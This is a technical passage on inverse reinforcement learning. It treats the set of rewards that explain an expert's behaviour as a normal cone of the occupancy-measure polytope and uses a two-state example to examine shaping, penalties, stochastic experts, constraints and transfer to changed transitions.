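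Erkin and colleagues consider a patient with liver disease who has a willing living donor and must decide when to accept the transplant. The states are levels of the MELD score, a measure of disease severity. In each state the patient either waits, and the disease may progress, or has the transplant, which ends the decision problem. Erkin and colleagues assume that the patient maximises expected QALYs. They start from expected life days unadjusted for quality, which serve as the prior reward, and look for constrained changes to them that make the observed decision optimal. The rates of disease progression, the expected life days and the observed decisions come from several sources of clinical data.

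The numerical results concern a patient who had the transplant earlier than would maximize life expectancy. The early transplant is optimal only if its value is at least that of waiting one more period and then choosing optimally. An analyst can satisfy this condition by raising the value of life after the transplant or lowering the value of life before it. The inverse program lowered only the pre-transplant values. The post-transplant values equaled the unadjusted life days, which surprised the researchers.

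Erkin and colleagues suggest that the patient may value a day with the disease at less than a full day, may want the decision over with, or both. The optimality condition cannot distinguish these explanations, because both lower the reward for waiting. Erkin and colleagues also report that the pre-transplant values "decrease in patient health". If this means that healthier waiting states received lower values, it fits wanting the decision over with better than it fits quality of life.

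Others looked for the cause outside the rewards. Sandikci, Nemati Proon and colleagues (2008), in *Are Living-Donor Liver Transplants Timed to Maximize Life Expectancy?*, compare patients' actual decisions with the timing that maximises life expectancy. Batun, Schaefer and Roberts (2010), in *Optimal Liver Acceptance Policies for Risk-Sensitive Patients*, start from the common belief that many living-donor transplants, especially for healthier recipients, happen too early by that standard, and examine whether patients' attitudes to risk explain this. A patient who dislikes gambling on the course of the disease, or who distrusts the estimated rates of progression, might have the transplant early while still valuing each day of life at the unadjusted figure. The inverse program can represent either motive only through the rewards, so its solution would imply that the patient places a low value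 on days before the transplant.

### Optimal from the start, or optimal everywhere

A transplant record also doesn't show what a patient who had the operation at a moderate MELD score would have done at a higher one. Chan and colleagues' restatement of Erkin's model nonetheless requires the equality V(s) = r(s,a) + γ·Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a)·V(s′) in every state, for the action that the patient's policy prescribes there, which presupposes a complete policy.

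The requirement comes from how they write the forward problem, which minimises the sum of V(s) over all states. Up to scale, this is the dual program with a uniform start distribution, under which every state is visited. Ng and Russell's inequality imposes the same requirement, since eliminating V uses an equality in each state. Kim and colleagues instead define the feasible reward set through the occupancy measure from μ0, as this report does.

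The set of rewards under which d_E is optimal from μ0 contains every reward under which a complete policy π is optimal in every state. The two sets are equal if the expert visits every state. Otherwise, the first set may be larger.

For an example, return to the variant in which the agent always starts in state 1, and let the expert stay there, so that nobody ever sees it in state 2. The one equality gives V(1) = 2·r(1,stay). The other three conditions are

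- V(1) ≥ r(1,move) + ½·V(2), which puts a ceiling on V(2);
- V(2) ≥ 2·r(2,stay), from staying in state 2;
- V(2) ≥ r(2,move) + r(1,stay), from returning to state 1 and staying there.

A suitable V(2) exists exactly when both floors lie at or below the ceiling, which is 4·r(1,stay) − 2·r(1,move). This leaves two inequalities:

r(1,move) + r(2,stay) ≤ 2·r(1,stay)

2·r(1,move) + r(2,move) ≤ 3·r(1,stay)

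The first inequality means that leaving for state 2 and remaining there is no better than staying, and the second means that moving back and forth forever is no better either. The prior reward (1, 0, 0.6, 0) satisfies both, since 0.6 ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ 3, so the observer has no reason to change it after seeing this expert.

Suppose, however, that the observer's software needs a complete policy and fills in "move" for state 2. Optimality in every state then also requires 2·r(2,stay) ≤ r(2,move) + r(1,stay), which becomes 1.2 ≤ 1 under the prior and fails. The observer would reject a correct reward because of an action the expert never took. Filling in equal probabilities for the two actions is worse, because the two sides must then be exactly equal. Filling in "stay" would be harmless under this prior, but the observer cannot know that from the behaviour.

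Only the equalities drop out at a state the expert never visits. The inequalities must still hold, because the rewards there affect whether the expert would do better by going there. If the observer also dropped the inequalities at state 2, V(2) could be arbitrarily low, and a reward of 5 for staying in state 2 would pass the test. But an expert in state 1 could then earn 5 by moving to state 2 and remaining there, against 2 for staying put, so its behaviour would be far from optimal. If no policy can reach a state from μ0, the rewards at that state are unconstrained.

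A reward makes d_E optimal from μ0 exactly when the expert's observed choices can be extended to the unvisited states to give a policy that is optimal everywhere. If d_E is optimal from μ0, choosing any action with zero advantage relative to V* in each unvisited state gives such a policy. Conversely, a policy that is optimal everywhere is optimal from μ0, and its behaviour in states it never visits does not affect its occupancy measure. In the example, a reward therefore explains the expert exactly when the observed choices, together with either "stay" or "move" in state 2, form a policy that is optimal everywhere.

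### The two inequalities of the running example

With the original start distribution, the expert that moves in state 1 and stays in state 2 visits both states, so the two definitions agree. The equalities hold on "1 move" and "2 stay":

V(1) = r(1,move) + ½·V(2)

V(2) = r(2,stay) + ½·V(2)

Their solution is V(2) = 2·r(2,stay) and V(1) = r(1,move) + r(2,stay). The inequalities belong to the unused actions. For staying in state 1 the condition is V(1) ≥ r(1,stay) + ½·V(1), and for moving in state 2 it is V(2) ≥ r(2,move) + ½·V(1). Substituting and doubling gives

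2·r(1,stay) ≤ r(1,move) + r(2,stay)

2·r(2,move) ≤ 3·r(2,stay) − r(1,move)

A reward explains the expert exactly when it satisfies both inequalities. We can check this by comparing the expert, whose occupancy measure is (0, 1/4, 3/4, 0), with its two neighbours on the polytope. The first is the policy that always stays, with occupancy measure (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0). Requiring the expert's return to be at least as high as this policy's gives the first inequality after multiplying by 4. The same comparison with the policy that always moves, whose occupancy measure is (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2), gives the second. The remaining deterministic policy, which stays in state 1 and moves in state 2, adds no further constraint because its comparison, scaled the same way, is three halves of the first inequality plus half of the second.

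The prior reward violates the first inequality, with 2 on the left and 0.6 on the right, and satisfies the second, with 0 against 1.8. Raising r(1,move) helps satisfy the first inequality but makes the second harder to satisfy, because it enters them with opposite signs. If the observer changes nothing else, r(1,move) must be at least 1.4 to make the expert leave state 1, and at most 1.8, because beyond that the expert would do better to leave state 2 as well and repeatedly collect the reward for moving out of state 1.

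## The feasible rewards as a normal cone

An observer who knows the expert's occupancy measure d_E accepts a reward r if no policy returns more than the expert does. As a set, the accepted rewards are

N(d_E) = { r : r·d_E ≥ r·d for every d in Φ }

The set of feasible rewards is the normal cone of Φ at d_E, which consists of all linear objectives that d_E maximises over the polytope. It is a cone because if d_E is optimal for two rewards, it is also optimal for their sum and for any non-negative multiple of either.

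For a polygon in the plane, the normal cone at a corner is the wedge between the outward perpendiculars of the two sides that meet there. Elsewhere on a side it is a single ray, and inside the polygon it contains only the zero objective. Φ has lower dimension than the reward space (2 versus 4 in the running example), so its normal cones also contain every objective that is constant over Φ.

### Shaping and penalties

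The optimality condition gives an explicit description of this cone. A reward makes d_E optimal exactly when

r = (E − γP)V − λ

for some potential V and some vector λ ≥ 0 that is zero on the support of d_E.

To prove this, we rearrange the definition of the advantage to get r = (E − γP)V + δ_V, which holds for every reward r and every potential V. The optimality condition requires a V whose advantages are never positive and are zero on the support. With λ = −δ_V, this is the requirement that λ be nonnegative and zero on the support.

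The first part is potential shaping, which adds V(s) − γ·(expected V of the next state) to a reward. It changes every policy's return by the same amount, (1 − γ)·μ0·V, because of the flow constraints. The second part, −λ, penalises state-action pairs the expert never uses, so it leaves the expert's return unchanged and cannot raise any other policy's return.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour obtain the same decomposition from a general formula for polyhedra, in which the normal cone at a point consists of combinations of the normals of all constraints that hold with equality there. The flow constraints always hold with equality, and the constraint d(s,a) ≥ 0 does so when the expert never uses the pair (s,a). Their theorem also covers regularised objectives and safety constraints, which add further terms.

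In the example, the rewards that explain the expert, who moves in state 1 and stays in state 2, are the vectors

( ½V(1) − λ₁, V(1) − ½V(2), ½V(2), V(2) − ½V(1) − λ₂ ) with λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0

The reward (0, 0, 0.6, 0) has V = (0.6, 1.2) and equals the shaping reward (0.3, 0, 0.6, 0.9) minus the penalties (0.3, 0, 0, 0.9). The prior reward r̂ = (1, 0, 0.6, 0) has the same entries on the expert's two actions, so its V must be the same. Its penalty on staying in state 1 would then be 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. Penalties cannot be negative, so r̂ is not feasible.

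If the expert visits every state, each feasible reward has only one such split, because the equalities on the support determine V. At an unvisited state, V can vary, and the penalties there vary with it.

### Four sources of ambiguity

The scale of the reward is one source of ambiguity, because doubling a reward leaves the optimal choices unchanged. Kim and colleagues remove this ambiguity by considering only non-negative rewards whose entries sum to one, so their feasible set is the part of the normal cone that meets these conditions.

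However, this normalisation does not fix the size of differences in return. The rewards (0, 0, 1, 0) and (1/8, 1/8, 5/8, 1/8) both satisfy it and explain the expert. The second is the average of the first and the constant reward 1/4, so it halves all differences in return. The expert beats the policy that always stays by 0.25 under the first reward and by 0.125 under the second.

Adding a constant c to every entry of the reward also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. It adds c to every return, because the entries of an occupancy measure sum to one. This is a special case of shaping with V(s) = c/(1 − γ) in every state. For any transition matrix P, (E − γP)V then equals c everywhere, because each row of P sums to one.

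In general, shaping lets the observer choose one number freely for each state. For example, shaping the reward (0, 0, 0.6, 0) with V = (−0.6, −1.2), the negative of the expert's value function, gives (−0.3, 0, 0, −0.9), the list of advantages relative to the expert's value. The original reward is positive only for staying in state 2, whereas the shaped reward is zero for the expert's actions and negative for all others. The two vectors are perpendicular, yet they give the same difference in return between any two policies and so rank all policies identically. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour credit Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) with showing that shaping never changes the set of optimal policies.

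Shaping rewards are also the only rewards that give every policy the same return, as long as every state has positive start probability. Suppose r·d is the same for all d in Φ. Some point of Φ has only positive entries, so we can shift it slightly in any direction z with (E − γP)ᵀz = 0 and stay inside Φ. Hence r·z = 0 for every such z, which implies that r is a combination of the columns of E − γP, so r = (E − γP)V for some V. The shaping rewards therefore form the linear part of the cone, and adding any positive or negative multiple of one to a feasible reward gives another feasible reward.

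Allowing rewards to depend on the next state adds another ambiguity, because the expert's return depends only on the average of r(s,a,s′) over s′. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with such rewards and point out that earlier analyses by Ng and Russell and by Cao and colleagues miss this structure. Four of the eight triples (s,a,s′) in the example never occur, so the observer can assign them any reward.

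The last source is the penalties, which can be arbitrarily large. The reward (−1000, 0, 0.6, 0) explains the expert's behavior as well as (0, 0, 0.6, 0) does, although the first makes staying in state 1 far worse than leaving and the second makes it only slightly worse. An expert that never stays in state 1 gives no evidence about which reward is closer to the true one. The observer learns only an upper bound on the reward for each unused action.

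### The dimension of the cone

The shaping rewards form a space of dimension |S|, because the columns of E − γP are linearly independent. We can add the penalties to this count only if no nonzero shaping reward is zero everywhere on the support.

This holds when every state has positive start probability, because the equalities on the support then determine V, and a shaping reward that is zero there must have V = 0. Each pair outside the support therefore contributes a new dimension:

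dim N(d_E) = |S| + (number of state-action pairs outside the support)

A deterministic expert leaves |S|(|A| − 1) state-action pairs unused, so its cone has |S| + |S|(|A| − 1) = |S||A| dimensions, as many as the space of rewards. In a process with 10 states and 4 actions, that is 40. Each extra action an expert uses lowers the dimension by one, so an expert that randomises between two actions in a single state has a 39-dimensional cone, which has measure zero in the space of rewards. The number of extra actions is also the dimension of the smallest face of Φ that contains d_E, so the dimensions of the cone and that face add up to |S||A|.

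If the expert never visits some states, the formula counts only the visited ones. In the variant where the agent always starts in state 1 and the expert stays there, the cone again has dimension 4, with one dimension from the visited state and three from the unused pairs.

If the cone is full-dimensional, a reward in its interior can change slightly in any direction and still explain the expert. The reward (0, 0, 0.6, 0) satisfies the two inequalities of the example with slack of 0.6 and 1.8. Changing each entry by at most 0.15 reduces the first slack by at most 4 · 0.15 = 0.6 and the second by at most 6 · 0.15 = 0.9, so the resulting rewards also explain the expert.

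### Inside the cone and on its boundary

An observer often wants a reward that explains the expert's behavior and also leads a new agent to behave the same way. Feasibility alone does not ensure this, because other policies may also be optimal. Under a constant reward, for example, every policy is optimal.

Whether ties occur depends on where the reward lies in the cone. The relative interior of a set is its interior when we view it within its own dimension, so that a flat disc in space has a relative interior although it contains no ball. For the normal cone, the relative interior consists of the rewards that we can write with a strictly positive penalty on every pair outside the support. Under such a reward, the return of any d in Φ is

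r·d = (1 − γ) · μ0·V − λ·d

and the maximisers are the occupancy measures that avoid every penalised pair. They form the smallest face containing d_E. If the expert is deterministic and visits every state, this face is the single point d_E, and planning with the reward reproduces the expert.

Kim and colleagues prove the same fact by a geometric argument that does not use the decomposition. Suppose that r is in the relative interior and that some occupancy measure y outside the smallest face ties with the expert under r. The cone also contains a reward r̄ that makes only the smallest face optimal, so the expert does strictly better than y under r̄. Because r is in the relative interior, a short enough step from r directly away from r̄ gives a reward that is still in the cone. The expert ties with y under r and does better under r̄, so y does better than the expert under the new reward. This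 contradicts the expert's optimality under every reward in the cone, so the tie is impossible.

On the boundary, other policies are optimal along with the expert's. The reward (0.3, 0, 0.6, 0) has penalties (0, 0, 0, 0.9), so staying in state 1 is as good as moving, and every occupancy measure on the edge between the expert's and that of the policy that always stays is optimal. Under (−1, 0, 0, 0), the expert's policy ties instead with the policy that always moves.

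Kim and colleagues warn that a linear program with only the feasibility constraints allows such degenerate rewards, and that a solver may return one depending on its objective or how it breaks ties. One of their remedies is to require a positive penalty on every state-action pair that no demonstrator used, which keeps the solution away from the boundary.

### The normal fan

So far the expert has been fixed. We can also ask how the cones of different experts fit together.

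Every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, whose occupancy measure is a vertex of Φ, so the normal cones of the vertices cover the whole space of rewards. When every state has positive start probability, different deterministic policies correspond to different vertices. A reward in the interior of one vertex's cone makes only that vertex optimal, so two such cones can meet only on their boundaries, where both policies are optimal. The normal cones of all the faces of Φ form its normal fan. Larger faces have smaller cones, and the cones of two vertices intersect in the cone of the smallest face that contains both.

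Müller and Montúfar proved that Φ has the same arrangement of faces as the set of stationary policies, whatever the transition probabilities. This arrangement determines how the cones of the fan fit together, so changing the transition probabilities tilts the walls between cones but never changes which cones share a wall. Each vertex's cone has one wall for every neighbour of that vertex.

In the example the space of rewards has four dimensions, but shaping accounts for two of them and makes no difference to the fan. For any reward there is one shaping that brings the rewards for both moves to zero. What remains is a reward of the form (u, 0, v, 0), with

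u = r(1,stay) − [ 2·r(1,move) + r(2,move) ] / 3

v = r(2,stay) − [ r(1,move) + 2·r(2,move) ] / 3

Two rewards have the same u and v exactly when they differ by shaping. A policy's return is, up to a constant, u·d(1,stay) + v·d(2,stay), so (u, v) is an objective on the quadrilateral that represents Φ in these two coordinates.

With u on the horizontal axis and v on the vertical axis, the fan has four rays from the origin, through the points (−1, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (0, −1). The rays are perpendicular to the four sides of the quadrilateral, and the four wedges between them are the cones of the deterministic policies.

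| Policy | Cone | Share of random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| move in 1, stay in 2 (the expert) | v ≥ 0 and v ≥ 2u | 28.5% |
| stay in 1, stay in 2 | u/2 ≤ v ≤ 2u | 13.4% |
| stay in 1, move in 2 | u ≥ 0 and u ≥ 2v | 28.5% |
| move in 1, move in 2 | u ≤ 0 and v ≤ 0 | 29.6% |

The conditions in the first row are the two inequalities that the optimality condition gave for the expert. The prior reward is at (1, 0.6), in the wedge of the policy that always stays. The reward (0, 0, 0.6, 0) and its shaped version (−0.3, 0, 0, −0.9) are both at (0, 0.6), inside the expert's wedge. Every constant reward and every shaping reward is at the origin, where all four cones meet.

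The expert and the policy that takes the opposite action in each state correspond to opposite corners of the quadrilateral, so the smallest face containing both is the quadrilateral itself. Their normal cones therefore meet only at the apex, and any reward that makes both policies optimal makes every policy optimal.

The angles in this drawing depend on our choice to set the rewards for moving to zero, so they do not measure how much of the reward space each policy occupies. To measure that, we project each reward perpendicularly onto the directions in which occupancy measures can differ. *STARC* (2023) uses the same projection to measure how different two reward functions are. Its distances agree, up to constant factors, with the angle between the projected rewards, and they give upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from optimising one reward when the other is correct.

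The last column of the table comes from these angles. If the four entries of a reward are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the projected reward is equally likely to point in any direction, so its chance of landing in a cone is the cone's angle divided by 360 degrees. For an observer with this prior, seeing the expert rules out about 71 per cent of the rewards.

Rewards that depend only on the state, as in Ng and Russell's original problem, lie on a single line through the fan, with u = [R(1) − R(2)]/3 and v = −u. Half of the line lies in the expert's cone and the other half in the cone of the opposite policy. No state-only reward except a constant one makes it optimal to stay in both states or to move in both.

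### When the transitions change

According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, the main motivation for inverse reinforcement learning is that a reward is the most succinct and transferable description of a task, because it does not depend on the transitions. An observer who learns what an expert wants could work out good behaviour in an environment where nobody has seen the expert act. The ambiguity of the reward is a more serious problem for this use than for others. Skalse and Abate note that inferring the real preferences matters little when the aim is only to imitate the expert, but is crucial when the aim is to understand what the expert wants.

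Shaping, constants and positive scaling preserve the ranking of all policies, as long as the transitions stay the same. Penalties can change it, because they lower each policy's return in proportion to how often it uses the penalised pairs. Under (0, 0, 0.6, 0), always staying returns 0.3 and always moving returns 0. Under (−1, 0, 0.6, 0), always staying returns −0.2 and always moving returns 0. The expert's policy ranks first under both rewards, with a return of 0.45, but the policies below it are ordered differently. That order matters if the environment changes and the expert's policy becomes a poor choice.

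Suppose, for example, that attempts to leave state 1 now succeed only one time in four. Under (0, 0, 0.6, 0) the agent should keep trying, because trying is worth 0.24 and staying in state 1 earns nothing. Under (0.25, 0, 0.6, 0), which also explains the expert's behaviour, staying in state 1 forever is worth 0.5, so the agent should give up. With the other three entries as given, the original behaviour implies only that the reward for staying in state 1 is at most 0.3, but the agent's best choice now depends on whether that reward is above or below 0.12.

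Shaping also causes trouble, although it is harmless in the original environment. The reward (E − γP)V is a shaping reward only for the transition matrix P. If the transitions change to P′, then

(E − γP)V = (E − γP′)V + γ(P′ − P)V

The first term on the right is a shaping reward in the new environment. The second is an extra reward that generally favours some policies over others.

Suppose the two actions in state 1 swap effects, so that "stay" now takes the agent to state 2 and "move" leaves it where it is. Under (0, 0, 0.6, 0), the agent should now choose "stay" in both states. The shaped reward (−0.3, 0, 0, −0.9) gives −0.3 for "stay" in state 1 and 0 for "move", so an agent that optimises it chooses "move" in state 1 and remains there forever. Its return under the original reward is 0.3, while the best possible is 0.45. Both rewards are in the interior of the expert's cone, and before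 the change they ranked all policies in the same order.

The shaped reward fails this badly because it depends only on which actions the expert takes, not on what they achieve. It is zero on the expert's actions and negative on all others, so copying the expert's original choices is optimal under any transition matrix. The cone of every deterministic expert contains such a reward.

Adding a constant is the only kind of shaping that is harmless in every environment. In the example, the original and altered transitions share only the constant shaping rewards. For any two transition matrices P and P′, this holds exactly when the combined matrix [E − γP, E − γP′] has rank 2|S| − 1, which is 3 in the example. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a pair of transition matrices with this property for any number of states, and from it a pair arbitrarily close to the original transitions. They conclude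 that with more than one state and no restriction on the rewards, the rewards that explain an expert can lead to different behaviour even after arbitrarily small changes to the transitions. Under a strictly convex regulariser, they prove that transfer requires recovering the reward up to a constant.

Without a regulariser, the zero reward alone makes transfer fail under their definition, even in the original environment. The exchanged actions show that removing such degenerate rewards does not guarantee transfer.

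Observing the same expert in a second environment narrows the feasible rewards to those in both normal cones. If the expert in the example has the reward (0, 0, 0.6, 0), the observer will see it choose "stay" in state 1 after the exchange. That excludes the shaped reward, under which "stay" is a mistake. The linear part of the intersection contains only constants, but the scale and, to some extent, the penalties remain undetermined. Skalse and Abate credit Cao and colleagues with showing that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity for experts that randomise in a particular way.

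Restricting the form of the reward can also work. In the example, the non-constant state-only rewards that explain the expert are those with R(2) > R(1). They all agree up to scale and a constant, so they lead to the same behaviour under any transitions. This depends on there being only two states. With three states, a state-only reward has two independent differences between states, and a single observed policy usually restricts their ratio only to a range. Rewards within that range can lead to different behaviour once the transitions change.

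## Stochastic experts and forced indifference

The expert in the running example has so far taken a single action in each state. Suppose it now stays in state 1 on one visit in a hundred and moves on the rest. Its occupancy measure becomes about (0.0025, 0.2487, 0.7487, 0). The pair "1 stay" has entered the support, so its advantage must be zero, and the upper bound on the reward for staying in state 1 turns into an equation:

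2·r(1,stay) = r(1,move) + r(2,stay)

Staying and moving in state 1 must now be equally good. This forced indifference applies to all the actions an expert takes with positive probability in the same state. Each such action beyond the first turns one inequality into an equation, which lowers the dimension of the cone of feasible rewards by one. In the example, the dimension drops from four to three.

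How often the expert takes the extra action makes no difference.

| Chance of staying in state 1 | Occupancy measure | Condition on staying in state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0.25, 0.75, 0) | 2·r(1,stay) ≤ r(1,move) + r(2,stay) |
| 1% | (0.0025, 0.2487, 0.7487, 0) | 2·r(1,stay) = r(1,move) + r(2,stay) |
| 50% | (0.1667, 0.1667, 0.6667, 0) | 2·r(1,stay) = r(1,move) + r(2,stay) |
| 100% | (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) | 2·r(1,stay) ≥ r(1,move) + r(2,stay) |

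Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find the same pattern in processes that stop after a fixed number of steps. Their description of the feasible rewards allows a penalty only on actions that the expert takes with probability exactly zero, and it doesn't otherwise depend on the expert's probabilities.

If the expert also moves out of state 2 on one visit in a hundred, its support contains all four pairs. No pair can then have a penalty, so the only feasible rewards are the shaping rewards, under which all policies are equally good. Although the expert stays in state 2 on 99 visits out of 100, only rewards that make it indifferent between staying and moving explain its behavior exactly.

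*Inverse Optimization: Closed-form Solutions, Geometry and Goodness of Fit* (Chan, Lee and Terekhov, 2017) shows that the same result holds for any linear program whose feasible set has full dimension. If the observed point lies in the interior of that set, no nonzero objective makes it optimal, however close it is to the boundary. Every inequality has slack at an interior point, so by complementary slackness every multiplier is zero. The objective is a combination of constraint normals weighted by these multipliers, so it is zero too. Φ has lower dimension than the space of rewards, so nonzero shaping rewards still make points in its relative interior optimal.

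### A jump in the normal cone

Let the expert's true reward be (0, 0, 1, 0), which rewards only staying in state 2. The best possible return is 0.75. An expert that stays in state 1 with probability ε falls short of this by ε/(8 − 4ε), or about 0.0013 when ε = 0.01. But the true reward violates the equation, whose left side is 0 and right side is 1, so requiring exact optimality excludes it.

Every feasible reward differs from the true reward (0, 0, 1, 0) by at least 1/4 in some entry, because changing each entry of the true reward by at most x shrinks the gap between the two sides of the equation by at most 4x. As the probability of a slip goes to zero, the loss it causes also goes to zero, but this bound stays the same.

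The normal cone at a point of a polytope depends only on the smallest face that contains the point. As ε decreases and the slip becomes rarer, the occupancy measure moves along the edge between "always stay" and the expert's corner, so its normal cone does not change. In the drawing of the normal fan, this cone is the ray through (1, 2) for every positive ε. At ε = 0 the occupancy measure reaches the corner, and the cone becomes the whole region v ≥ 0, v ≥ 2u.

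Close enough to a corner, every point of the polytope lies on a face that contains the corner, so its cone is part of the corner's cone. A small enough slip can therefore remove correct rewards from the feasible set but cannot add wrong ones. Planning with one of the remaining rewards may still produce a poor policy. Under (0.5, 0, 1, 0), which satisfies the equation, always staying earns as much as the expert's intended policy. An agent that plans with this reward and breaks the tie the wrong way earns 0.5 under the true reward instead of 0.75, a loss about 200 times as large as the loss from the slip.

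Metelli and colleagues prove that similar inverse problems have similar feasible sets. This doesn't contradict the results above, because the theorem guarantees continuity only for changes that leave the expert's support alone, such as small changes in the transition probabilities. For rewards between −1 and 1, if two problems are a distance ρ apart, their feasible sets are at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ) apart, where the distance between two sets is the farthest that any reward in either set lies from the other set. But ρ jumps to at least 1 as soon as one expert uses an action that the other never uses. The bound is then at least 1, and the largest possible distance between the sets is 2.

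### When the ties are real

If the expert really is indifferent, the equation is correct and very informative. In the example, it leaves a single ray of the fan, so all feasible rewards except the shaping rewards agree up to shaping and positive scale. More generally, an expert that visits every state and uses all but one state-action pair determines the reward up to shaping and scale, unless the reward is trivial.

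If the expert takes every optimal action with positive probability, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) assumes, the observer can treat each unused action as strictly worse. This excludes the boundary of the cone and, if the expert leaves any action unused, the trivial zero reward. The paper concedes that the assumption may be demanding but argues that getting it wrong does little harm to planning, because the learnt reward still makes no suboptimal action optimal. Skalse and Abate show that knowing all the optimal actions determines the reward only up to changes that preserve the set of optimal policies.

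Even the claim that only the support matters needs an assumption about how the expert breaks ties. The 2022 paper points out that an expert could in principle encode its whole reward function in the digits of the probability with which it picks one of two tied actions. The probabilities add no information beyond the support only if they depend solely on which actions are tied.

Exact ties are also improbable. The rewards that satisfy the equation fill three of the four dimensions, so an observer whose prior spreads smoothly over all rewards gives them probability zero. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that an optimal agent in an ordinary decision process will typically use a single action in each state. An expert that randomises is therefore probably not exactly maximising r·d over Φ, and the observer has to decide what it is doing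 instead. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) shows the effect of this choice by defining three feasible sets for the same demonstrations: one for an optimal expert, one for an expert that also values randomness, and one for an expert whose return falls short of the best by at most a fixed amount.

### Slips and mixed populations

Suppose the expert intends to move in state 1 and stays there only by accident. The return changes linearly along the edge from always staying to always moving in state 1, so it rises, falls or remains constant over the whole edge. If the intended policy is at least as good as the one with slips, the return does not fall towards the intended policy. This condition is the original inequality, 2·r(1,stay) ≤ r(1,move) + r(2,stay), which the true reward satisfies. To use it, the observer must know which action was the accident.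 A frequency of 1% suggests that an action was the accident, but at 50% the frequencies don't indicate which action was. An observer who is unsure can instead allow the expert a small shortfall in return. With a tolerance of 0.0013, the true reward is feasible again.

Randomness can also come from pooling the records of several people. Suppose half of a population has the reward (1, 0, 0.6, 0) and always stays, while the other half has (0, 0, 1, 0), moves in state 1 and stays in state 2. The pooled occupancy measure is (1/4, 1/8, 5/8, 0). A reward makes an average of two occupancy measures optimal only if it makes both of them optimal, so any single reward that explains the pool must explain both groups. It must therefore satisfy the same equation as before, which makes staying and moving in state 1 equally valuable. Neither group's reward does, since staying is worth 2 and moving 0.6 under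 the first, and 0 and 1 under the second. If the second group instead did the opposite of the first in both states, only shaping rewards would explain the pool.

A single agent that stays in state 1 with probability 2/3 at each visit also has the occupancy measure (1/4, 1/8, 5/8, 0), as an earlier example showed. An observer can distinguish this agent from the mixed population by its sequence of actions. A member of the mixed population who has stayed in state 1 twice is certain to stay a third time, while the randomising agent stays with probability 2/3. If the records identify individuals, the observer can compute an occupancy measure for each person and avoid the problem.

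### A wider objective

The other two explanations change the expert's optimisation problem. The expert may face limits on long-run costs, or its objective may contain a term besides reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour treat both at once. Let the columns Ψ₁, …, Ψ_k list k costs for each state-action pair, and let F be the set of occupancy measures in Φ with Ψ_i·d ≤ b_i for every i. The expert maximises

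r·d − f(d) over d in F

where f is a continuous convex function that they call a regulariser. A subgradient of f at d_E is a vector g with f(d) ≥ f(d_E) + g·(d − d_E) for every d. If f is smooth, the gradient is the only one.

Their theorem states that, under a mild condition on the constraints, d_E is optimal exactly when r is the sum of a subgradient of f at d_E and an element of the normal cone of F at d_E. Written out,

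r = g + (E − γP)V + Σ_i ξ_i·Ψ_i − λ

V is any potential. Each multiplier ξ_i is nonnegative, and is zero unless limit i binds, meaning the expert uses its whole allowance. The vector λ is nonnegative and zero on the support. With no regulariser and no limits, this is the familiar decomposition into shaping and penalties.

To see that the condition is sufficient, write n for the normal-cone part, so that r = g + n. For any d in F, the definition of g gives

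r·d − f(d) ≤ r·d_E − f(d_E) + n·(d − d_E)

and the last term is zero or negative because n is in the normal cone. So d cannot do better than d_E. The converse is a standard result of convex analysis, and it is where they need the condition on the constraints.

### Limits on long-run cost

Under the earlier rule that caps the weight on staying in state 1 at 1/4, an agent with the prior reward r̂ = (1, 0, 0.6, 0) stays there with probability 2/3. An observer who ignores the cap concludes that the agent is indifferent in state 1 and rejects r̂, because 2 is not 0.6. With the cap, the cone gains the direction Ψ = (1, 0, 0, 0), and

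r̂ = (0.3, 0, 0.6, 0) + 0.7·Ψ

The vector (0.3, 0, 0.6, 0) satisfies the equation, so r̂ is feasible. The equation relaxes to 2·r(1,stay) ≥ r(1,move) + r(2,stay), and the cone has four dimensions again. The multiplier on the cap is 0.7, so the agent's return would rise by 0.7 for each unit by which the rule raised the allowance.

Such rules can explain only a limited amount of randomness. Adding a slack variable for each of the k limits gives a linear program with |S| + k equations, and a vertex of its feasible set has at most |S| + k positive variables. Each visited state needs one of them, and each limit that doesn't bind uses another for its slack. An expert that visits every state and is at a vertex therefore takes at most one extra action per binding limit. For example, one speed limit can explain why a driver alternates between two actions in one state, but it can't explain why the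 driver does so in ten states unless several policies are optimal.

An observer who doesn't know the constraints can often still fit the behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that when f is strictly convex, the constrained problem has the same solution as an unconstrained one with the reward r − Σ_i ξ_i·Ψ_i for suitable multipliers. But the inferred reward can give wrong predictions when the constraints change. In the example, the observer would infer a reward of 0.3, instead of 1, for staying in state 1, and would not predict that the agent always stays there once the constraint is removed.

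They tested this in a grid of 36 cells with four moves and two restricted areas. The expert received a positive reward in only two cells, and the learner saw the expert's exact occupancy measure. They lifted the restrictions after learning. When the learner had looked for rewards only on the boundary of the grid, its occupancy measure differed from the expert's by a total of about 10⁻⁷ if it had accounted for the restrictions and 0.24 if it had ignored them. When it had allowed a reward in every cell, the differences were 0.02 and 0.28. Since the learner had perfect data, these errors come from its model of the expert.

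### Entropy

The most common regulariser in inverse reinforcement learning rewards randomness itself. The entropy of a policy in a state is −Σ_a π(a|s)·log π(a|s), which is zero when the agent always takes the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The agent collects β times the entropy at each step, on top of its reward, for some β > 0. In terms of occupancy measures, the regulariser is

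f(d) = β · Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) · log[ d(s,a)/ρ(s) ]

Its derivative with respect to d(s,a) is β·log π(a|s). As the probability of an action approaches zero, the derivative goes to minus infinity, so the first sliver of probability that an agent gives to a neglected action gains more than any finite reward could cost it. Every optimal policy therefore uses every action, the penalties λ vanish, and in the absence of binding limits the feasible rewards are

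r = β·log π_E + (E − γP)V

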